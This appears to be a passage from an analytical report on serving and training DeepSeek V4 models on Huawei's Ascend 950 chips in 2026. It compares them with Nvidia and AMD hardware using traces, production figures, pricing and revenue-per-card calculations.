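| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.6 or 1.4 | 4 |

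The best 950PR has almost 90% of the 950DT's computing speed but only 40% of its memory bandwidth. Reading the whole memory once takes 80 milliseconds on a 950PR and 36 on a 144-gigabyte 950DT. If each decoding step read all of it, each user would get at most 12 or 13 tokens per second from the 950PR and 28 from the 950DT. The slower memory matters much less in prefill.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports a later test of a 950PR with 28 Cube cores. Shan and Patel gave its Vector cores a growing number of small memory-reading jobs. The time per read rose gradually to 182 nanoseconds with 56 jobs, then jumped to 391 with 64. This fits a chip with 56 Vector cores, two for each Cube core, where further jobs wait for a second round. The chip also had 128 gigabytes of memory, and neither of the white paper's two 950PR grades combines that amount with 28 Cube cores. Shan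 and Patel attribute the variety to manufacturing defects. Huawei sorts both its compute dies and its memory by quality and pairs the weaker parts with each other, whereas Nvidia sorts only the compute dies.

### A trace of V4 decoding on the 950DT

In June, Shan and colleagues published a trace of V4 running on the 950DT, showing when each operation on a chip started and finished. It covers three decoding steps on 16 ranks, which are cooperating processes that normally run on one chip each. The model is listed as V4-Pro in the heading but as V4-Flash in the description. Each rank handles attention for its own users and holds a share of the experts. If the experts and the load are spread evenly, 15 of every 16 visits to a routed expert go to another rank.

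The trace divides the work into streams. Operations in the same stream run in order, while those in different streams can run at the same time if the chip has free cores. A decoding step goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI CPU plans how to divide the attention work among the cores. It does this once per step, and the layers reuse the plan.
2. In each layer, the chip prepares the queries, merges recent tokens into compressed cache entries and uses the indexer to score the existing entries. Huawei's software can overlap these operations. In layers that merge four tokens at a time, the merging can take place entirely during other work and add no time.
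3. The chip sends its tokens to the routed experts and receives tokens from other chips. While the routed experts are working, it also runs the shared expert.
4. The final layer and the output stage, which produces the scores for the next token, run in a separate stream. Shan and colleagues think Huawei's compiler arranges this so that the software can treat the main sequence as complete while the last operations continue.

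The planning in step 1 is necessary because users' conversations differ in length. In a layer that merges tokens in groups of four, the indexer has to score 25,000 entries for a user with 100,000 tokens of context, but only 500 for a user with 2,000. If each user got one Cube core, most cores would soon be idle. The AI CPU therefore assigns parts of the longer conversations to several Cube cores and tells the Vector cores which partial results to combine. On Nvidia's GPUs, the open-source library FlashInfer does similar planning on the server's main processor. In the trace, Huawei's planning takes a tiny fraction of the step and overlaps completely with other work.

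Running operations in parallel helps only if they don't compete for the same cores. Huawei's software controls how many Cube and Vector cores each operation gets. Shan and colleagues report that the shared expert ran alongside the routed experts without slowing them.

Huawei's combined operators for communication and computation also appear in the trace, one for sending tokens to the experts and another for returning the results. Ordinarily, a kernel prepares the data, writes it to memory and stops, and then a separate communication routine sends it. A combined operator does both in one program, which avoids the pause between them and some of the copying. DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel goes further and covers the entire MoE layer.

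### How much the trace can prove

Shan and colleagues credit the trace images to SemiAnalysis and Huawei. The 950DT was not yet generally available, so Huawei very probably supplied the trace. If genuine, it is good evidence that Huawei had working kernels for V4's new attention types and could run them in parallel on several chips. It would be hard to produce such a trace with a rough port that fell back on slow, generic code.

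The trace is much weaker evidence of how well the 950DT serves customers. Huawei could choose which three steps to show, and the steps come from the smaller model on 16 chips, where communication is easier than across hundreds. Longer conversations would probably make the planning take longer. The trace also doesn't show how much time the overlap saves, which would require a second run with the overlap turned off, and it can't show whether the model's answers were correct.

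Huawei's benchmarks report V4's time per decoding step, which avoids a common problem with published speeds in tokens per second. V4 can guess several tokens ahead and keep those that prove correct, so its tokens per second depend on how predictable the text is. If a step takes 30 milliseconds and produces one token plus any correct guesses, the user gets 100 tokens per second with an average of two correct guesses, and 83 with an average of 1.5. Customers can calculate their own speed from Huawei's step time and their own average. Shan and colleagues praised this method and said they had speed measurements for V4 on Huawei's chips, but withheld them for a later comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200.

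Owners of older Ascend chips needed a converted model. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide updated after the model's final release in August, uses weights that developers had quantized again for Ascend. The model needs four A2 servers or two A3 servers with eight devices each. Huawei had also specified four A2 servers for V3 in early 2025, although V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters. The guide's example settings limit the context to 135,000 tokens, while V4 supports a million. They also include an option to overlap the shared expert with other work, so at least one technique in Huawei's trace was available in open-source software.

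### Launch day on Nvidia and AMD chips

Shan and colleagues tested V4-Pro on Nvidia and AMD chips from the first day. They conclude that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN had proper launch-day support, but they measured speed only on Nvidia and AMD chips. For CANN, they relied on Huawei's documentation and the trace.

| Software and chip | At launch | By early June |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang and vLLM on Nvidia's B200 and B300 | Worked with DeepSeek's original weights | B300 about three times as fast in SGLang |
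| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Could not run V4-Pro correctly | Ahead of its rivals with large batches |
| SGLang on AMD's MI355X | 1 to 2 tokens per second per user | More than 100 times the throughput |
| AMD's ATOM on the MI355X | One request at a time | Up to 512 requests at a time |
| CANN on the Ascend 950DT | Working kernels, with Huawei's own benchmarks | No published comparison with Nvidia |

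LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that SGLang supported both inference and reinforcement learning for the model, with code written specifically for its new attention, mHC and 4-bit experts. SGLang's developers probably had details of the model before its release, as Huawei did.

Software can run a model without supporting it correctly, as happened with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference software. One of its mHC kernels could only process lists of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro uses lists of 7,168. At first, a check stopped the program with an error message. Nvidia's engineers then removed the check instead of fixing the kernel, and for more than a week the program ran V4-Pro without an error message but produced invalid text. A trace of that faulty version might well have looked normal.

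V4-Pro was at first too slow to use on AMD's MI355X. SGLang could not load the original mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights, so Shan and colleagues used a version converted to FP8. Many operations had no tuned kernel and fell back on generic code from the machine-learning library PyTorch. AMD's engineers replaced these operations one by one. The first update brought the largest relative gain, and support for 4-bit experts followed a few days later. Once AMD had a fast mHC kernel, the MI355X overtook Nvidia's older H200 at some settings. By late May, the MI355X's throughput had risen more than a hundredfold.

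### How long a day-0 lead lasts

CANN had a large advantage over AMD's software on launch day, but most of it probably disappeared within about a month. AMD's hundredfold gain was possible only because it had started so far below what its chip could do. The gain came almost entirely from software, so a poor launch-day result was weak evidence about the hardware.

Nvidia's software kept improving too. On the B200, throughput per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold between launch and early June. PyTorch reports that by June the GB300 could serve 2.1 times as many tokens as on launch day at 40 tokens per second per user, and 2.6 times as many at 80 tokens per second per user with speculative decoding. Huawei therefore had to keep tuning its own software to avoid falling further behind.

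Older Nvidia chips are a more direct rival to Ascend in China than AMD's MI355X. In August, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reported 271 tokens per second for a single user on one server of H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and 383.7 for the much newer B300. Single-user speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so the H20's much slower arithmetic has little effect on it, and the gap would probably be wider in a busy service. Still, a Chinese company that already owned H20s could gain a lot from new software without buying any Ascend chips.

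A lab that needs to serve its new model immediately still benefits from support on the first day, even if other platforms catch up a month later. But the chipmaker has to redo much of the work whenever the architecture changes. V4.1-Flash dropped one of V4's two kinds of attention after only five months, so it could not use the kernels Huawei had written for that kind. The working relationship that gives Huawei's engineers early access lasts longer than the kernels, as do the experience and tools they gain from each launch.

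### DeepSeek's prices and the shortage of chips

Good software could not make up for a shortage of chips. At launch, V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash. DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and expected the price to fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes shipped in large numbers, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. Even so, V4-Pro launched at $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI and $25 for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

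The price did fall, but not when DeepSeek had predicted. It offered a 75% discount as a promotion and made it permanent in May, before the promised supernodes had shipped in volume. Digital Pakistan notes that DeepSeek did not confirm whether a better supply of Ascend chips had made the cut possible. In August, during the half-year when the supply was supposed to improve, DeepSeek raised prices again. These are its prices for V4-Pro in yuan per million tokens, from LongPort's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave*, Digital Pakistan and Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026):

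| | Input already in the cache | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 24 April | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| After the permanent cut in May | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| From mid-August, peak hours | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |
| From mid-August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

During peak hours (9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time), output costs more than it did at launch. Even off-peak, all three prices are higher than in May.

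DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares the new system to electricity pricing. Higher daytime prices encourage customers to move non-urgent work to other hours, which makes most sense if DeepSeek was short of computing power during the day. DeepSeek's August announcement (DeepSeek, 2026) mentions more flexible scheduling but not Ascend.

Prices are an unreliable guide to chip deliveries, because demand also affects them and DeepSeek may have set the May price low to attract customers. The August version was also better at agent tasks, which can use a lot of tokens. New Ascend systems may therefore have arrived, but too few to meet demand. DeepSeek had linked a lasting price drop to these systems, and that drop had not happened by the end of August.

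## September to December 2026: DeepSeek publishes its Ascend code and operating figures

When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it published its fused kernel for Nvidia's chips but not the Ascend version. On 30 September 2026, it released Ascend 950 support for six of its software tools. Its announcement credited Huawei with full support and described a supernode of 128 Ascend 950 chips on which the two companies had jointly tuned computation and communication, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). The announcement is much more direct evidence of cooperation than anything in the V4 report, but it concerns software and the system around the chips, and doesn't show that either company changed a model or chip design for the other.

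### Six tools for the Ascend 950

| Tool | What it does | What another team can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| TileLang | Compiles kernels written in the TileLang language | Writing kernels for any model |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices | Most language models, if their number formats match |
| DeepEP | Moves tokens between chips that hold different experts | Other MoE models |
| TileKernels | Provides ready-made kernels written in TileLang | Models with the same operations, or as worked examples |
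| FlashMLA | Computes DeepSeek's sparse attention | Models that copy this attention design |
| DeepSelect | Probably picks the best-scoring cache entries, judging by its name | Other models with sparse attention |

All six correspond to tools DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia's chips, according to the business reporter 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*. A team that built its software on the Nvidia versions should find moving to Ascend easier because it already knows how the tools fit together.

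TileLang had become more important to DeepSeek since V3.2-Exp, whose model card recommended it for readability and research. DeepSeek now called a universal high-level language the first priority for an independent Chinese software ecosystem.

The attention library is the best documented of the six. On the Ascend 950, 赵 reports 425 teraflops for sparse attention in prefill and 372 in decode. After an update in late November, DeepSeek said the kernels used 98.5% of the chip's computing power in prefill and 86.1% in decode. Dividing each speed by its percentage gives the same peak, about 432 teraflops. That is a little under half the best 950DT's FP8 speed, so the kernels probably compute in 16 bits on a lower grade of chip.

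On Nvidia's B200, FlashMLA reaches 1,350 and 1,024 teraflops, about three times the Ascend figures. The B200 is capable of more than 2,000 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so the Nvidia kernels leave at least a third of its capacity unused. Better programming could hardly speed up the Ascend prefill kernel, so DeepSeek will need faster chips to make it much faster.

The November update also brought DeepEP to 90–95% of the physical limit of the chip-to-chip connections. That result covers groups of 8 to 32 cards, while the joint supernode has 128.

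### SemiAnalysis's measurements and its account of the trade

Three weeks after the release, Shan and Patel published their measurements of a 950PR, including the memory test that showed it has 56 Vector cores. The test used chains of reads in which each read returned the address of the next, so the chip could not overlap reads within a chain. With up to 18 jobs running, a read took about 134 nanoseconds, roughly a quarter less than with all 56 cores busy.

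They then ran a chain through 128 megabytes of memory on each Cube and Vector core separately, and compared how the delay changed with the address. The cores fell into two groups that matched the two compute dies, presumably because each die reaches some parts of the memory sooner than others. They also timed one core while another either read memory or only computed. The slowdowns showed which subsystems share a path to memory, such as numbers 0, 2 and 4.

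A kernel programmer can use such a map to spread memory-heavy work over different paths, but it is less useful for predicting how fast a model will run. DeepSeek's operating figures come from the 950DT, which has the same compute die but different memory, so the grouping of the cores may carry over but the delays in nanoseconds will not. In one reading, the card drew 203 watts with no program running, which affects running costs.

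Shan and Patel see the September release as the result of a trade between Huawei and DeepSeek. Huawei has its own Pangu models but no leading lab whose models it could use to show that its chips work, while DeepSeek has the models but can't buy the computing power it needs. Huawei supplies chips and their software, and DeepSeek supplies demanding workloads and engineers who make the chips useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

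The account fits the facts well and explains why DeepSeek would spend scarce engineering time on another company's chip. I am more cautious about its description of the Ascend software as already mature.

The attention kernels show what DeepSeek's engineers can achieve on operations they care about, but a team with a different kind of model may still have to write and tune its own kernels.

### DeepInfer

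On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its own serving framework, which passes users' requests to these kernels. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that the company had declined to release its full inference engine in April 2025. DeepSeek explained at the time that the engine was an early offshoot of vLLM, closely tied to its internal cluster software, and that its small research team had no time to maintain a large public project.

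DeepInfer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies modify it and use it commercially. It supports one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and loads the updated version of 17 October by default. It runs on only two chip families, the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's SM100 (the code name for the Blackwell architecture of the B200 and GB200). The Ascend version also needs servers with Arm-based main processors, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026).

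US rules bar the sale of Blackwell chips in China, and DeepInfer doesn't support the older H800s and H20s that many Chinese companies own. A company that wants to run DeepInfer on chips it can legally buy in China therefore needs the Ascend 950.

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and two parts, an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer. According to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, it uses about 8 billion parameters per token for reading and 16 billion for writing. DeepInfer runs only the last 128 tokens of each prompt through the decoder layers, which DeepSeek says nearly halves the computation in prefill. This especially helps on Ascend, whose biggest disadvantage is its slower arithmetic, but it saves the same share of the work on Nvidia's chips.

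During decoding, a small draft model proposes five tokens at a time. The main model can check several proposals in one step, but checking those it will reject wastes computing power. DeepInfer therefore estimates how likely each proposal is to be right and checks only the most promising ones. Riley reports that this cuts the number of checks by about 30% and raises throughput by an estimated 4 to 7%.

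DeepSeek left several parts of its service out of the release because they depend on its internal systems. *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本* (刘, 2026) lists the KV cache system, the separation of prefill and decode machines, and load balancing between copies of the model. DeepSeek has described how the cache and the load balancing work, but users must build them themselves. The smallest setup that DeepSeek calls efficient uses 128 chips, 64 for prefill and 64 for decode.

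刘 also reports that compatibility with several makers' chips was one of DeepSeek's goals when it began to design the inference system for V4.1-Flash, which suggests that the system was not built for Huawei alone.

The October release contained Ascend code, but all the published benchmarks came from Nvidia chips, and two features that keep a model's output identical from run to run worked only on those chips. On 1 December DeepSeek published the optimized Ascend code that it uses in its own service. The release covers kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). 赵 lists deterministic sampling among the additions, which should remove at least part of the difference from the Nvidia version.

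### Two hours of production traffic

With the code, DeepSeek published figures from its live service on 950DT machines linked into 128-chip supernodes. They cover 4 to 6 p.m. on 1 December. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives most of them:

| Measure | Result on the 950DT |
|---|---|
| Average input per request | 98,440 tokens |
| Median time to first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Output speed per stream | 137.9 tokens per second |
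| Share of input tokens found in the cache | 97.2% |
| Prefill per card at full load, without cached tokens | 26,030 tokens per second |
| Prefill per card at full load, with cached tokens | 929,600 tokens per second |

In each stream, which is one answer being written, the user saw a new token about every 7 milliseconds. Nine out of ten requests got their first token within 459 milliseconds, according to 赵.

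These numbers are better evidence than Huawei's trace from June, because they describe real requests over two hours, and other teams can now run the code on their own chips. But they come only from DeepSeek and cover one model on one type of machine. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, the chips carry large-scale user traffic, but DeepSeek's announcement doesn't give their share of its total traffic.

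### How caching multiplies prefill throughput

An average request contained 98,440 tokens, but the server already had cache entries for 97.2% of them, leaving about 2,760 to process. At 26,030 tokens per second, one card needs 0.11 seconds for those, compared with 3.8 seconds for the whole prompt. A median wait of 277 milliseconds for such long prompts would hardly be possible without the cache.

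The larger throughput figure counts every input token that the service handles, including those it only looks up. If a fraction *h* of the input is in the cache, each token that the card computes stands for 1/(1 − *h*) tokens of input:

26,030 / (1 − 0.972) ≈ 929,600

The card does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases. The result is very sensitive to the hit rate:

| Share of input in the cache | Input tokens per second per card |
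|---|---|
| 0% | 26,030 |
| 90% | 260,300 |
| 95% | 520,600 |
| 97.2% | 929,600 |
| 99% | 2,603,000 |

A service with a 95% hit rate would handle just over half as many tokens per card as DeepSeek, using the same chips and code.

DeepSeek's cache hit rate is high partly because of the work its customers do. An AI agent editing a program, for example, may send its whole history to the model again after every step, with only the latest result added. The rate is also high because DeepSeek keeps cache entries for a long time. According to 卜's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, it stores them for three days for agents and seven days for chatbot users, in a storage system of about 100 petabytes. The entries for the most recent tokens stay in the servers' memory for only about three minutes. If they have expired when the user returns, the server recomputes the last 128 tokens.

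The formula assumes that reading the cache doesn't slow the card down, which is plausible for V4.1-Flash because its cache is small. At 890 bytes per token, a card working at full speed must receive about 0.8 gigabytes of cached data per second. With V3's 70 kilobytes per token, it would need 63 gigabytes per second, more than an H800's network connection can carry. The attention design therefore contributes as much to these figures as the Ascend code. DeepSeek provides other teams with only the model and the code, so they must supply their own storage and customers.

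### The comparison platform

DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with what it called a competing product, without naming it. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) gives the ratios, and the commentator 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, gives the competitor's prefill speed:

| | Ascend 950DT | Competing product | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output speed of one stream at low load (tokens per second) | 332 | about 353, from the ratio | 94% |
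| Prefill per card, uncached (tokens per second) | 26,030 | about 78,000 | 33% |
| Decode throughput per card | not stated | not stated | 42% |
| Revenue per card-hour (yuan) | 117.9 | 318.1 | 37% |

The competing product is almost certainly an Nvidia Blackwell chip. DeepInfer supports only the Ascend 950. According to 龙, in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, DeepSeek had given a limit of 80,000 prefill tokens per second per GPU in October, very close to the 78,000 in the comparison. 赵 concludes that the chip is probably the B200 or GB200, because FlashMLA's speeds on the B200 show a similar gap.

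It's harder to tell whether the comparison is with B200 servers or GB200 racks, and it may include both. DeepSeek uses ordinary eight-card machines for prefill and supernodes of 64 to 128 cards for decode. Among Nvidia's systems, B200 servers would suit prefill and GB200 racks would suit decode. DeepSeek has not published what its clusters consist of, and it's unclear whether it owns Blackwell chips or rents them abroad.

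The Ascend 950DT comes closest to the B200 in single-stream speed. When few people use the service, each chip has little to read or compute for the next token because the model is spread over many chips, so fixed delays such as sending messages and starting kernels take up much of the time. The 950DT has only half the B200's memory bandwidth, so the 94% figure suggests that Huawei's network and DeepSeek's scheduling keep these delays short.

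Under heavy load, the chips' raw capacity matters more. In decode, the 950DT reaches 42% of the GB200's throughput, somewhat below the 50% it has of the GB200's bandwidth. If the October limit of 16,000 decode tokens per second per Nvidia GPU still applied, the Ascend figure would be about 6,700. In prefill, the 950DT reaches 33% of the GB200's throughput with only about a fifth of its peak FP8 speed, so DeepSeek's software evidently gets more out of the Ascend chip relative to its specifications, as it does in the attention kernels.

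DeepSeek described the results as among the best in the world for both latency and economy. The latency claim is fair, but the 950DT is well behind on throughput per card, and whether it is economical depends on its price.

### Revenue per card is not cost per card

DeepSeek calculated revenue by multiplying the tokens each card handles by the company's off-peak prices. For V4.1-Flash, these are 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones, according to 大G看科技. A fully loaded prefill card processes about 94 million new tokens an hour, worth 93.7 yuan. Cached tokens add 65 yuan, bringing the hourly total to 158.8 yuan. Including them raises the token count 35.7-fold but revenue only 1.7-fold.

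The published figure of 117.9 yuan is lower, partly because it is based on an assumed load of 80%. It presumably also averages over prefill and decode cards and includes the output that customers pay for. The two hours fell in DeepSeek's peak period, when prices double, so the same traffic would be worth 235.8 yuan per card-hour at those prices.

The Nvidia comparison figure of 318.1 yuan is higher than the overall revenue of $38 per GPU-hour, or about 253 yuan, that DeepSeek reported in October. Better software since then or a different mix of traffic is a more likely explanation than unequal load assumptions. The October figure is almost exactly 80% of 318.1, which could mean that the Nvidia figure assumed full load and the Ascend figure 80%, making the comparison unfair to Huawei. But correcting for that would raise Ascend's share to 46%, which is higher than its share in either prefill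 or decode. The published 37% lies between those two shares, as it should if both chips had the same load.

DeepSeek charges customers the same price whichever chip serves them, so the revenue ratio is another measure of throughput, with prefill and decode weighted by DeepSeek's prices. It does not reflect the cost of cards, electricity or buildings. 腾讯科技 calls the October figure theoretical billing income and notes that DeepSeek did not disclose its costs or how much of the traffic customers paid for.

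The Ascend card's 117.9 yuan is worse than the B200's higher figure, because a lower number means that the card does less billable work. Some investors' news services got this wrong. 中财网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) presents the 117.9 yuan as the card's hourly cost and praises it for being only 37% of the B200's.

The two chips are equally economical when each yuan of cost brings in the same revenue:

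Ascend cost per hour / Nvidia cost per hour = 117.9 / 318.1 ≈ 0.37

If the cards were the only expense and lasted equally long, a 950DT would have to cost 37% as much as the Nvidia card, but running costs can change that figure. Suppose an Nvidia card costs 300,000 yuan and runs for four years, or about 35,000 hours. That is 8.6 yuan per hour, and electricity, cooling and other running costs add 3 yuan, for a total of 11.6. The 950DT may then cost 37% of that total, or 4.3 yuan per hour, including its running costs. If those are 2 yuan per hour, 2.3 yuan is left for the card itself. Over the same lifetime, that comes to about 80,000 yuan, or 27% of the Nvidia card's price. If running costs are only 1.1 yuan per hour, the card could cost 111,000 yuan.

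Real prices are hard to find. 中财网 puts the monthly rent of a 950DT machine at 90,000 yuan and that of a B200 machine at 335,000. If both machines contain eight cards, renting an Ascend card costs 27% as much as renting an Nvidia card, well below the threshold, and each yuan of rent brings in about 38% more revenue on Ascend. These rents need confirmation because 中财网 is the source that confused revenue with cost.

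The result would probably be different outside China. 龙 gives a typical overseas rent of $2 to $4 per hour for a top GPU, or roughly 13 to 27 yuan. To compete with that, a 950DT would have to rent for 5 to 10 yuan per hour, compared with nearly 16 in China. Ascend's apparent advantage thus depends on the high price of Blackwell chips in China, which is partly due to export controls.

For a company that can't get Blackwell chips at an acceptable price, the number of cards it needs matters more than the break-even point. At DeepSeek's traffic and prices, about 2.7 Ascend 950DTs bring in as much revenue as one Blackwell card.

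## Training on Chinese chips, 2025 to late 2026

The Ascend code that DeepSeek published in late 2026 runs finished models. Training a new model on Chinese chips is much harder. Some of the evidence that it can be done comes from technical reports with measurements, but some comes only from announcements or from press stories citing unnamed sources.

### Why training is harder to move than inference

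V4-Pro's weights take up about 870 gigabytes when the model is in use. Training usually takes about 16 bytes for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters: two for the weight, two for its gradient (which the software uses to adjust the weight), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. That comes to almost 26 terabytes, about 30 times as much, not counting intermediate results.

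A training run uses hundreds or thousands of AI chips, or accelerators. Each processes part of a batch, and they combine their gradients before starting the next batch, so they all have to wait for the slowest. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from the state-owned operator China Telecom, describes one source of delay. Each accelerator gets its tasks from a CPU in its server. If a logging program briefly occupies that CPU, one accelerator starts late and others have to wait. China Telecom's engineers reserved CPU cores for training and moved background programs to other cores. Throughput rose by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192.

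Failures also become frequent at this scale. If each chip broke down once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours. Engineers usually have to stop the training run, replace the faulty machine and restart from the last saved copy of the weights, whereas an operator serving a model can switch off the affected machines while other copies of the model keep running.

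Training also requires more dependable arithmetic than inference. A rounding error during inference affects one answer, but during training it can feed into the weights and distort everything that follows. Training runs sometimes have loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error, and a bad spike can do lasting damage. On an unfamiliar chip, engineers first have to find out whether the model, the software or the hardware caused the spike.

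Inference kernels cover only the forward pass, so training requires a second set for the backward pass. These can be far slower. For *SLAI T-Rex*, engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute timed V4's sparse attention on the 910C before tuning it:

| Layers that merge | Forward pass (milliseconds) | Backward pass (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens into one entry | 4.17 | 24.3 |
| 128 tokens into one entry | 0.88 | 32.9 |

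A lab can thus have fast inference kernels for a new architecture and still be unable to train it at a reasonable speed.

### Huawei's Pangu models

In spring 2025, Huawei published two detailed accounts of training large models on its Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model trained on 13.2 trillion tokens. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model much closer to DeepSeek's. Both give the share of the chips' peak speed that went into calculations the model needed, which falls when the chips wait or move data.

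| | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 billion | 718 billion |
| Ascend NPUs | 8,192 | about 6,000 |
| Share of peak speed before further tuning | 43% | 18.9%, on about 4,000 NPUs |
| Share of peak speed after tuning | 52% | 30.0% |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. This gives about 1.07 × 10^25 operations for Pangu Ultra and slightly fewer for V4-Pro's pre-training. Pangu Ultra's run would have taken around 11 weeks if each NPU was about as fast as one die of a 910C.

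A year before V4 came out, Huawei had therefore completed a training run with about as much arithmetic as V4-Pro's. But a dense model is easier to train efficiently. Every token takes the same path through it, so engineers can plan the work in advance, and most of it is large matrix multiplications, which suit the Cube cores.

Much of Huawei's tuning went into reducing idle time. Its engineers divided the layers among eight stages, which pass work along like an assembly line. The later stages have nothing to do at the start of a batch, and the earlier ones have nothing to do at the end. With *p* stages and *n* portions of work per batch, the idle share is:

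(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

Huawei ran 128 of these assembly lines side by side, so a batch of 2,048 texts gave each of them 16. The idle share was 7/(7 + 16), or about 30%. A larger cluster raises this share because more lines split the same batch. Huawei then assigned each stage six thin slices of the model instead of one thick one, so that the first results reached the last stage sooner. This cut the idle share to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%.

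The run had no loss spikes. *Pangu Ultra* attributes this to smaller starting weights and to a limit on how much each layer can change the numbers passing through the model. The software rescales each layer's output before adding it to those numbers, using a factor that starts out inversely proportional to the square root of the number of layers. For attention in this 94-layer model, the factor starts at 0.283/√94, or about 0.03. In a test on a 13-billion-parameter model, the standard design produced spikes and the modified one did not. Spikes are common in training large models, so these changes addressed the model's depth, not a fault in Ascend. Still, the smooth run is good evidence that the chips' arithmetic was stable enough.

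The MoE model used the chips less efficiently, partly because its tokens have to travel between experts. Huawei spread the experts over groups of four servers. It sent only one copy of a token to each of the other servers, where the chips passed it on locally, much as DeepSeek had done on the H800. After this and other changes, the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or a trillion in about eight days.

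Huawei chose the model's dimensions by simulation, as it did for the smaller Pangu Pro MoE. The best eight of roughly 10,000 designs included one with the same depth, width and number of experts as DeepSeek-V3. The chosen design had the same 61 layers but was wider, with 7,680 numbers per token instead of 7,168. A wider model does more arithmetic for each byte it moves, which suited Ascend chips, whose computing speed is high relative to their bandwidth. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for one forward and backward pass on the full cluster, and the measured time was 17.2 seconds.

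The detailed timings leave little reason to doubt that the runs took place, even though Huawei had an interest in showing that its chips could train large models. The timings are weaker evidence that an outside lab could have done the same, because Huawei's model team could get help from the people who designed the chips and wrote their software.

### DeepSeek's reported failure in 2025

DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train R2, the successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), an August Financial Times article, cited three people familiar with the matter, who said that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend after it released R1 in January. DeepSeek ran into "persistent technical issues" with the chips while training R2, and went back to Nvidia for training but kept Huawei's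 chips for inference. According to the article, the problems were the main reason for the delay in R2's launch.

The account relies on unnamed sources, and later coverage added little independent support. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) cites the same three sources. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, and credits this to people who had spoken to Reuters. Its story matches the Financial Times account so closely that it is probably the same reporting and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

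It is still plausible. SiliconANGLE mentions complaints about the chips' stability and the speed of the connections between them, and quotes Berkeley researcher Ritwik Gupta as saying that Huawei's software was thought to be inferior to Nvidia's. All three problems matter more in training than in inference. DeepSeek had also built its training software around Nvidia's chips and used FP8, a number format that the Ascend chips of the time could not multiply in.

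The story doesn't contradict Huawei's papers. Huawei had trained its own models with its own software, while DeepSeek would have had to move a different architecture and a large body of code to Ascend, under pressure to release a new model soon. The "technical issues" could have been broken chips, missing kernels or unstable arithmetic. Better software can fix missing kernels fairly quickly, but fixing unreliable hardware may require a new generation of chips. If the failure happened as reported, it suggests that Ascend wasn't ready for DeepSeek in the first half of 2025, but it doesn't show that the chips couldn't train a large model.

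### China Telecom and other developers

China Telecom has since provided the best-documented example from outside Huawei. In November 2026, *TeleChat to Xing4* described a family of MoE models called Xing 4:

| Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 billion | 4 billion | Ascend NPUs | Open-weight |
| 285 billion | 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pre-training described in the report |
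| Trillion scale | Not stated | Ascend NPUs | In training |

China Telecom says it trained the 29-billion-parameter model entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building and training models. It isn't possible to tell from the published weights which chips were used, so the hardware claim depends on China Telecom's own account, though that account is detailed.

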